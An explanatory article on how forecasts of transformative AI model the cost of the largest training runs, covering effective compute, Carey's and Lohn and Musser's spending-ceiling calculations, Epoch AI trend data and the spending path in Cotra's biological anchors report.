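# How AI forecasts model the shift from rapid spending growth to growth at the pace of the economy

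## What is a spending path, and why do AI forecasts need one?

A spending path is an assumption about how much the most expensive AI training run will cost in each future year. Forecasters need one when they treat computing power as the main limit on AI progress. They usually try to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimate when a developer could afford that much. The answer depends on the price of computation, the quality of the techniques, and how much someone will be willing to spend on a training run, which the spending path specifies for each year.

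Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known forecast of this kind. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, breaks the report into two questions: how much computation the training would take, and how likely it is that someone can afford it in a given year. The answer to the second depends on trends in algorithms, computing prices and willingness to spend. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes the forecast date as when the amount AI labs can spend equals the cost of the required training run.

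### From dollars to effective compute

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, a developer feeds the network examples, compares its output with the right answer, nudges the numbers and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Bigger networks need more arithmetic for each example, and harder tasks tend to need more examples or longer ones. The unit for counting all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4o, a model from 2024. (10^25 is ten trillion trillion.)

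Price-performance is the number of FLOP that one dollar buys. Many developers rent their chips by the hour, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, needs about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million, or roughly 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Denain and Wu use utilizations of 15% to 35% for the main part of training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00. At the extremes of those ranges, the same run costs $12 million or $56 million. Outsiders' estimates of training spending can easily be off by a factor of two, even when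 the FLOP count is right.

Price-performance improves as chipmakers improve their products. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or roughly ×1.4 a year. The improvement is uneven. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, price-performance was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then about doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The price of renting chips can also rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, when supply was tight.

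Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations that later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Language models seem to have improved faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 2.83 a year, halving every eight months.

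Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one measure by multiplying training FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, combining a 300,000-fold increase in raw computation with a 25-fold gain from better algorithms.

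### One year's growth

The identity behind these forecasts is a multiplication:

effective compute = training spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, where each step is one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). The table shows this calculation for one year, once with fast spending growth and once with 3% growth, about the rate of the whole economy. The rates are round numbers chosen for illustration.

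| | Fast year | Orders of magnitude | Slow year | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training spending | ×2.5 | 0.40 | ×1.03 | 0.01 |
| Price-performance | ×1.35 | 0.13 | ×1.35 | 0.13 |
| Algorithmic progress | ×3 | 0.48 | ×3 | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | about ×10 | 1.01 | about ×4.2 | 0.62 |

So spending accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute in a fast year and almost none in a slow one. Effective compute still quadruples in the slow year because, in this calculation, chips and algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

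To get a date from this, a forecaster assumes a compute requirement, stated in FLOP with the base year's algorithms, and finds the first year in which effective compute exceeds it. Suppose the requirement is a million times (six orders of magnitude) the effective compute of today's largest run. At the fast rate, developers would meet it in six years. If spending growth slowed to 3% a year immediately, they would need nearly ten.

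The round numbers can be compared with measured trends. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs, with the price of the hardware spread over its useful life, had grown ×2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Epoch AI's November 2026 trend figure for training costs is higher, at ×3.5 a year, and its figure for price-performance is ×1.49 a year. Multiplied together, they give ×5.2, close to the ×5 a year that Epoch AI measures directly for the computation used to train frontier language models. With Epoch AI's rates for spending and price-performance in place of the round ones, and algorithms still at ×3, the fast year becomes about ×16 and the slow year about ×4.6.

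Authors also divide the growth differently. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) arrives at tenfold yearly growth too, but from ×4 for raw computation and ×2.5 for algorithms. At ×4 a year, computation grows sixteenfold in two years. If chips double in efficiency in that time, spending has to rise eightfold, which means it almost triples each year.

The algorithmic rate is the least certain of the three. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of ×2 to ×6 a year. The falling price of running models with public weights at a fixed score on a test of science questions provides some separate support for ×3. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the algorithmic part of that fall at ×3.22 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That interval is wide enough to matter as much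 as anything in the spending column.

Multiplying the factors is also a problem because it assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same factor at every budget, and that it would have arrived whatever developers spent. Pilz and colleagues use a more careful formal model, in which performance is a general function of the compute budget and that function shifts upward over time by an amount that can vary with the budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to care about this variation, because many of the measured gains may come from the growth in computation itself and not from a steady stream of new ideas. That would happen if, for example, some techniques help much more in large runs than in small ones. Since the computation in notable models grew about ×4.1 a year, the historical record would make a gain that depends on scale look like one that came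 with the passage of time.

If this is right, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress, and ×4.2 is too high for the slow year. With no algorithmic progress at all, the figure would be about ×1.4. The true figure is presumably between the two, but most simple forecasts use ×4.2 without comment.

### Three quantities called "AI spending"

The spending in the identity is training spending, which is the cost of the computation for the most expensive final training run of a given year. A final training run is the one that produces the released model. Developers seldom publish its cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these figures gives a cost of about $130 million at the low end and about $1.2 billion at the high end.

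R&D compute spending is what a developer spends on computation for final runs and experiments, excluding the cost of serving users. It is much larger than spending on final runs alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu calculate that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in the matching period. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Headline figures often include the cost of serving users, which was a further $1.8 billion for OpenAI in 2024. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, for example, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that covers compute and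 infrastructure as a whole.

Capital spending is what companies pay for chips, data centers and power, regardless of how they later use them. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the AI capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, including some leases and power contracts that will only provide capacity later. Most of these companies don't do the training runs that the forecasts cover. OpenAI, for example, owned hardly any AI hardware in 2024. It paid cloud fees to use Microsoft's, and Microsoft did the capital spending. Much of the hardware is also used for other work. Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped frontier developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the rest ran the recommender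 systems that choose posts and advertisements.

The three quantities differ in growth rate as well as size, so a forecaster can't convert one into another with a fixed ratio. In Epoch AI's figures, training costs have grown ×3.5 a year and the large cloud companies' capital spending about ×1.7. A developer can outgrow the industry for several years by renting a larger share of the existing chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. Someone who compared the ×1.7 with a path that assumed ×2.5 for training spending would wrongly conclude that the slowdown had already begun.

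Forecasters can also go wrong by inferring training spending from a company's total computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, yet Epoch AI found that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model that year, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A forecaster relying on the company's total would have expected a larger final training run. A spending path fitted to one measure therefore cannot be checked against another. Capital spending limits how much computing power developers can rent, but it does not measure how much they actually rent.

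### Fast growth, then slow growth

Some forecasts assume a spending path without mentioning money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that if training compute kept growing about fivefold a year until 2030, the largest runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much computation as today's. At Epoch AI's current rate, cheaper chips would supply a factor of about 7 over five years. Extending the computing trend therefore means assuming that developers will supply the remaining factor of about 400 by spending more.

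Training budgets cannot multiply every year for long, because the size of the economy limits how much can be spent. Many forecasters therefore use a two-regime path, in which training spending grows several-fold a year until some date and at about the pace of the economy afterwards. That date is called the switch point, or sometimes the reversion date. Real budgets are unlikely to change pace overnight, but this simplification is useful because it reduces a complicated economic process to two growth rates and a date.

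A forecaster then has to estimate when rapid growth in training spending will give way to slow growth, and what would cause the change. With the round rates above and a requirement six orders of magnitude away, assuming an immediate switch rather than no switch changes the forecast by less than four years. A nearer requirement would narrow that range. A more distant one would widen it, and so would algorithms that improve only while budgets grow. Spending paths can also be compared with what spending has done since forecasters began drawing them, using the measure that each path describes.

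## Why can't training budgets keep growing several-fold a year?

Suppose the most expensive training run costs $1 billion today and the cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's current trend figure. In a little over four years, the run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US output in 2021. Less than four years later, it would cost more than the entire US output of 2021. Economic growth would barely delay this, because an economy growing 3% a year grows by about a third in ten years, while a budget growing 3.5-fold a year grows about 275,000-fold.

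This arithmetic is hard to argue with. Forecasters have had much less success in using it to predict when growth will slow.

### Carey's calculation

Much of the debate goes back to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 blog post in which OpenAI estimated the computation used in well-known training runs. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, the computation used in the largest runs rose 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year. OpenAI attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought growth could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware.

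Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how many years that left:

years left = log10(ceiling ÷ present cost) ÷ yearly growth in cost, in orders of magnitude

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He set the spending ceiling for a government at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, which is roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. He set the ceiling for a company at $20 billion, about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. Assuming that the price of computation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, he estimated that the trend could last 5 to 6 years with a government's spending and 3.5 to 4.5 years with a company's. If specialized chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, it could last about ten years.

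A calculation in Carey's footnotes mistakes a length of time for a rate. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure in OpenAI's original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes. At that pace, computation grows tenfold every 0.969 years, or 1 ÷ 0.969 = 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting the yearly fall in prices (1/12 or 1/4 of an order of magnitude) leaves cost growth of 0.95 or 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, so cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey instead subtracted the price trend from 0.969 itself and got 1.13 to 1.39 years.

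| Ceiling | Distance from $10 million, in orders of magnitude | Carey's years left | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion (company) | 3.3 | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| $200 billion (government) | 4.3 | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| $200 billion, with chips 1,000 times cheaper | 7.3 | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

The correction is small because 0.969 is close to 1. The dollar figures don't matter much either. When cost grows tenfold in little more than a year, raising the spending ceiling tenfold delays reaching it by little more than a year. Starting from $1.5 million, Epoch AI's later estimate for AlphaGo Zero's final run, would also add about a year.

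Carey described his results as upper bounds, since the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected. He thought it could last much longer than a decade only if economic output started growing by an order of magnitude or more each year, presumably because of very powerful AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction, because by then companies would have run out of money and the government could fund the trend for at most about another year.

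### The whole economy as a ceiling

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a generous ceiling: the whole of US GDP. Lohn and Musser priced computation at what Google charged to rent its TPU v3 chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP), and assumed that the chips always ran at their advertised maximum speed. These choices deliberately keep the cost estimates low. They give $1.65 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, though Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably closer.

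They then projected the 3.4-month doubling forward. A training run on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would have passed US GDP. They also projected that it would pass the yearly cost of the Apollo program in October 2024, but they put that cost at 2.2% of GDP, while Carey estimates about 0.5% from NASA's peak budget. Using Carey's share makes the date only seven months earlier.

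Cheaper computation makes little difference to the GDP date. With prices held constant, Lohn and Musser put it in June 2026. It moved to November 2026 when they let the FLOP per dollar double every four years, and to May 2027 when they let it double every two years. Even the two-year doubling subtracts only 0.15 from cost growth of 1.06 orders of magnitude a year.

They found a similar limit in the supply of chips. By December 2025, a training run on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, that date would have been one year later. They also doubted that developers could coordinate so many chips, because the chips have to exchange results, which slows the run. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might have broken already.

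### The trend broke early

The trend in training compute had already broken. Lohn and Musser themselves noted that GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, compared with the 20,000 expected from the trend line. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a 2021 note in which Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled just after OpenAI published its post. GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, and Lyzhov put the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 at more than two years.

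Lack of money can't have been the cause, at least not in the sense that Carey, or Lohn and Musser, had in mind. In Epoch AI's cost estimates, AlphaGo Zero held the spending record for about four years, until the language model Megatron-Turing NLG broke it at $2.1 million, about a ten-thousandth of Carey's ceiling for a company.

The choice of data explains part of the break. OpenAI fitted its line to 15 systems, ending with AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its computation to play simulated games against itself. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems and found a doubling time of about six months from 2010 onwards. For the large-scale models that companies began to train in late 2015, they estimated about ten months, but with only 16 models the range is wide, from about 8 to 17 months.

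There was probably a real slowdown as well. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that growth in training compute among models that ranked in the ten largest at release slows to ×4.2 a year after about 2018, even without the two largest AlphaGo systems. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP.

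Training computation kept growing rapidly after the 3.4-month doubling ended. If it had grown 4-fold a year from GPT-3, a run in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 5-fold a year, it would have used 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. On Lohn and Musser's trend line, a run that month would have used almost 2 × 10^27 FLOP, about ninety times as much as GPT-4, and cost nearly $10 billion.

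Growth has continued at the slower rate since. Epoch AI finds that training compute among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to a company statement discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there points out that the largest may have used more.

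In VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019), Jerome Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, correctly predicted that the use of computation would keep growing, but more slowly than tenfold a year. However, the limit he put on spending was too low. In a passage that IEEE Spectrum reprinted, he said that experiments then cost seven figures and would never reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that." OpenAI later said that it spent $100 million on GPT-4, a nine-figure sum.

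Lohn and Musser did better on this point. They estimated that a model with a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million, and thought a government could easily afford even $2 billion. They were less accurate in expecting developers to turn from larger runs to better algorithms and specialized applications. A follow-up, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), fitted a downward-bending line to the record-setting models. Lohn judged, correctly so far, that nobody could return to the trend of the 2010s. He also saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive to build larger models, but developers have kept multiplying their training compute, which suggests they still thought the gains were worth the money.

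Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in February 2019, that it was at least as natural to read OpenAI's trend as a reason to expect very capable systems later. Many people had read it as a reason to expect them sooner. If computation had grown faster than people realized, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they realized, and the growth would also reach its limits sooner. Progress would then slow before AI had got very far. He compared this to drug research, where people treat it as bad news when spending grows exponentially but new drugs arrive at a steady pace.

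The growth of computation did slow, as he expected. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years it covers as in the two before, speeding up in April 2024. Those four years don't cover 2019, so a slowdown around then remains possible, but they show that capabilities can improve faster without a return to tenfold yearly growth in training compute. The acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

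### Slower growth and a later limit

Slower growth only delays the point at which training budgets reach the limits set by the size of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI reused Carey's method in 2022. In January 2023, Ben Cottier applied the same formula to estimates of dollar costs in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, asking when a single run would cost $233 billion. He counted only the computation for the final run, so his starting costs match training spending better than Carey's $10 million does.

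| Starting cost | Growth a year | Year the cost reaches $233 billion | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3.27 million, mid-2022 | ×3.1 (all systems) | 2032 | 2031 to 2036 |
| $3.27 million, mid-2022 | ×1.6 (large-scale systems) | 2047 | 2035 to 2071 |
| $200 million, 2025 | ×2.0 (Cottier's own impression) | 2036 | 2032 to 2065 |
| $380 million, 2025 | ×1.6 (Cottier's overall view) | 2040 | 2033 to 2062 |

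The $3.27 million is his estimate for Minerva, a Google language model and the most expensive system in his data. He acknowledged that the last two rows rest partly on intuition. He expected cost growth to slow and thought his estimates of past costs were biased.

His starting cost for 2025 has held up well, falling within the estimated range for GPT-4.5, but his growth rate now looks too low. A year later, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Starting from the same $380 million, the cost of the largest run would reach $233 billion in 2032 at their ×2.4 a year and in early 2030 at the current ×3.5. Changing only the growth rate brings his date forward by about ten years.

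The spending ceiling matters more when growth is slow, so slow-growth forecasts need a better estimate of it. If spending grows ×1.6 a year, raising the ceiling tenfold delays reaching it by five years, compared with less than two at ×3.5. But all these dates assume that spending grows at a single rate until it reaches the ceiling, and the tenfold growth that OpenAI measured ended when the largest runs still cost a few million dollars.

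## How did the biological anchors report draw its path?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the cost of the largest training run would double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025. It would then double about every two years until a single run cost 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, it would grow with that economy, at 3% a year. Her amounts are in 2020 dollars.

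| Period | Spending doubles every | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To 2025 | 6 months | ×4 | 0.60 |
| From 2025 to the ceiling | 2 to 2.5 years | ×1.41 to ×1.32 | 0.15 to 0.12 |
| At the ceiling | 23 years | ×1.03 | 0.01 |

Most of the slowdown comes in 2025, when a $1 billion run would still be far below 1% of GDP. If spending had kept doubling every six months, the largest run would have reached 1% of GDP early in 2029. This first and larger change of pace therefore comes from Cotra's estimate of what companies would be willing to pay, not from the size of the economy.

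### The scale-up to $1 billion

Cotra started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, which used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. In passages quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she guessed that some company had already trained an unreleased or proprietary model with two to eight times as much computation, at a cost of $2 million to $8 million. She wanted to forecast when a training run would finish, and she expected a delay before anyone published it.

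Her figures imply that AlphaStar cost about $1 million. Ten doublings in five years turn $1 million into about $1 billion, so the six-month doubling time fits if spending starts from AlphaStar's cost. If it starts between $2 million and $8 million, doubling every seven to nine months would be enough to reach $1 billion in five years.

Cotra also thought it quite likely that a run costing at least $20 million would finish by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Going from the first figure to the second in a year means doubling every six months. At that pace the cost would pass $1 billion in the autumn of 2023, so her milestones are consistent with growth slowing before 2025. If the cost doubled every 10 to 13 months after 2021, it would still reach $1 billion during 2025.

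Cotra had two reasons for expecting companies to pay. The pace seemed consistent with recent growth in spending and with the resources of companies such as Google. Excitement about deep learning was also high enough that several companies could budget a few hundred million dollars for a run, even if it at first produced little beyond promising research results. This second reason supports a run of a few hundred million dollars better than one of $1 billion. Cotra's conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million. If nothing else changed, spending that started there would reach the ceiling four to five years later.

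The model covers 2025 to 2100, so the earlier scale-up affects its results only through the $1 billion cost of the largest training run in 2025. If spending did not double every six months but the largest run still cost $1 billion in 2025, the results would be the same.

### The climb to 2040

For the next stretch, Cotra chose a level of spending for 2040 and worked backwards to a growth rate. She imagined a company that had already spent $1 billion on a training run and had an enormous incentive to spend more, because it had a chance of training a transformative model. She then asked how much this company would be willing and able to spend over the next couple of decades.

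At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Cotra thought such companies could spend tens of billions fairly quickly on a lucrative enough project. Their market values were about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that one company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by about 2040.

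The final training run would take only part of that money, because a project also has to pay for salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments. Cotra's intuition was that the whole project could cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for the final run. She settled on $100 billion for the run.

Given her premises, $100 billion is a moderate choice, though the range they imply spans a factor of 20. Cash of $50 billion to $100 billion plus the borrowed money makes $150 billion to $600 billion. Dividing by 2 to 10 leaves $15 billion to $300 billion for the final run, with a geometric midpoint of $67 billion. If the companies grew only as fast as an economy expanding 3% a year until 2040, the range would become $28 billion to $560 billion and the midpoint about $125 billion.

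The ratio of project cost to run cost is somewhat doubtful. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's ratio was about ten in 2024, even excluding salaries. A project to build one model might spend differently from a company with many products. But at a ratio of ten, a $100 billion run would require a $1 trillion project, about the market value of one of these companies in 2019.

A bigger gap in the argument is that it gives a level for spending to reach but not how quickly companies would reach it. By Cotra's own account, a large company could already have found tens of billions of dollars in 2019. Yet if spending doubles every 2.5 years from $1 billion in 2025, the largest run doesn't cost $10 billion until 2033. Companies would have to be holding back for some other reason, perhaps because they wanted to see returns before spending more. The model has no input for this. It joins the two dates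 with a smooth curve, though a path that shot up to $100 billion by 2028 and then stayed there would fit the same endpoints.

Hadshar raised a related doubt in a companion post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, arguing that assuming a clear incentive to build a transformative model looks more like an upper bound than a median. Companies may not know or believe that such a model is within reach.

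### Two years or two and a half?

Going from $1 billion to $100 billion takes 6.64 doublings, or one every 2.26 years over 15 years. Cotra rounded this to about two years in her text, and Epoch AI also used two years in a 2022 summary on which she gave feedback. But her model used 2.5 years. Hadshar reports that Cotra, when reviewing the post, agreed that it made sense to treat 2.5 years as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. In the companion post, Hadshar admitted to being a bit confused about where the 2.5 came from.

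The table gives the cost of the largest run under both doubling times, if spending keeps growing at the same rate until it reaches the ceiling. The figures are based on US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020, growing 3% a year.

| Year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.5 years | Ceiling (1% of US GDP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4 billion | $282 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $327 billion |
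| 2040 | $181 billion | $64 billion | $379 billion |
| 2045 | $440 billion | $256 billion | $440 billion |
| 2050 | $510 billion | $510 billion | $510 billion |

In 2040, the two-year path is 80% above $100 billion and the 2.5-year path is about a third below it. The two-year path reaches the ceiling in 2042, and the 2.5-year path reaches it in 2047. The paths are furthest apart in 2042, when they differ by a factor of 3.3, and they are identical once both have reached the ceiling. With Cotra's other inputs, the discrepancy could move the date when a given compute requirement is met by at most about a year and a half.

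Cotra's two-year path passes $233 billion late in 2040, the same year as in Ben Cottier's overall projection for Epoch AI. Her 2.5-year path passes it in 2044.

Real spending would presumably not run at full speed into a ceiling and then abruptly slow down, and Cotra's path doesn't do this either. Hadshar describes the doubling time as lengthening on the way to the cap, and the model's input is specifically the doubling time at the start of the period, in 2025. The inputs are enough to reconstruct a path of this kind, although other curves would fit them too. If the share of GDP spent on the largest run follows an S-curve (a logistic curve), then:

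spending in year t = 1% of GDP in year t ÷ (1 + 242 × e^(−g × (t − 2025)))

The constant 242 sets spending at $1 billion in 2025. The growth constant g is about 0.32 for an initial doubling time of two years and 0.25 for 2.5 years. At first, the exponential term dominates the denominator and spending grows almost exponentially. As that term shrinks, the denominator approaches 1 and spending approaches the ceiling. This formula is a reconstruction, not Cotra's own.

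On the S-curve, spending is only about half the ceiling in the year when unchanged growth would reach it, so the bend matters about as much as the choice between doubling times of 2 and 2.5 years. Cotra's "about two years" also fits better on this curve. An initial doubling time of two years gives about $125 billion in 2040, and 2.1 years would give $100 billion. The 2.5-year input gives $56 billion, a worse fit than before. Perhaps Cotra chose 2.5 years out of caution, but the argument from company finances doesn't lead to it.

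### One percent of GDP

Cotra based her ceiling of 1% of GDP for a single training run on two government megaprojects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, an average of 0.34% a year, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% a year. Her Apollo average is well above Carey's 0.5% for the peak year, but the ceiling is generous by either Apollo figure.

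Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP allows more spending than it appears to, because it covers only the computation for the final run, while the megaproject figures cover whole projects. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, a run at the ceiling implies a project costing 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is between Manhattan and Apollo, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's 3.6%. If the ratio is ten, keeping the whole project at Apollo's share would mean lowering the ceiling for the run to 0.36% of GDP, which spending that doubled every 2.5 years would reach in 2043 instead of 2047.

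Hadshar also considered the megaprojects an upper bound. Governments might never get involved in this way, and a company could spend 1% of GDP on one run only if wealth became very concentrated. Hadshar's best guesses were a $650 million run in 2025, halfway between Cotra's conservative and main figures, and a doubling time of three years afterwards. If the ceiling stayed at 1% of GDP, spending would not reach it until 2054 under those guesses.

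Once spending reached the ceiling of 1% of GDP, Cotra saw no reason for it to grow faster than the economy. She assumed it would then grow 3% a year, close to the average US growth rate over the preceding few decades. At that rate, the cost of the largest training run would rise to about $2.2 trillion by 2100, still 1% of GDP.

### Why GDP and not a firm's expected profit?

In an online discussion of the draft, a reader questioned basing the ceiling on a national economy. Multinational companies might see themselves as global, in which case world output would be the natural measure. The reader thought this might raise the ceiling about fourfold. On Cotra's path, that would delay reaching it by four to six years.

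Cotra replied that she had considered using a share of world output. But whenever she did, she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected coordination to remain weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. The lower percentage would partly offset the larger base. She chose national GDP because it offered more reference points, and said she felt pretty uncertain about it.

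Cotra also described a way to estimate the ceiling from a firm's expected profit. A forecaster would estimate how much economic value a transformative model would create worldwide, what fraction of it the developer could keep, and how large the leading firm would be by then, and use these estimates to work out how much a rational firm should invest. She thought there was a lot of room for such an analysis, but her model doesn't include one.

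Expected profit could easily justify spending more than 1% of GDP on a training run. For example, suppose a model raised the output of a $100 trillion world economy by 10% and its developer kept 1% of the gain. The developer would earn $100 billion a year, and a few years of that would justify a run costing several hundred billion. If it kept 10%, it could justify several trillion. So expected profit doesn't set a firm ceiling on spending unless the forecaster knows what share the developer can keep, and competition could make that share very small.

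The reader pointed out that companies or rich owners might also spend more than a profit calculation would justify, for instance from exploration or philanthropy budgets. Cotra thought underspending was more likely, because transformative AI could bring unprecedented profits and a company might be unable to raise all the money worth investing. If so, access to capital would set the limit, and spending would again depend on company finances and the size of the economy.

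### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022, Cotra published an update to her forecast. A market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, and she now considered a $1 billion training run by 2025 a little less likely than when she wrote the report. By itself, this pointed towards later dates, but her median date for transformative AI moved ten years earlier, from 2050 to 2040.

One reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar buys. Her 2020 figures used the rental price of Nvidia's V100 chip. Its successor, the A100, was 2 to 3 times as powerful per dollar, and large companies paid only a third to a half of the prices she had used. Developers had also raised utilization from about a third to perhaps a half. Together, these corrections multiply the FLOP per dollar by nearly ten. If the largest run in 2025 cost $300 million, it would still use almost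 three times the FLOP she had expected from $1 billion.

She had also lowered her requirements for transformative AI. She now thought that automating most AI research might be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up everything that followed. She therefore expected transformative AI to require less computation, which made the later, more speculative parts of the spending path less important. Still, she put only about a 15% chance on training a transformative model for less than $10 billion.

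Cotra acknowledged that she had projected spending, chip prices and algorithms as simple trends without much thought. Her original model treats the three trends as independent, although they might all speed up together. Lucrative AI products could attract more investment in research on both chips and algorithms, and AI systems could do some of that research themselves.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that Ajeya Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend was close and that her largest error was in algorithmic progress. However, it describes willingness to spend as money for chips and data centers, which is capital spending rather than training spending.

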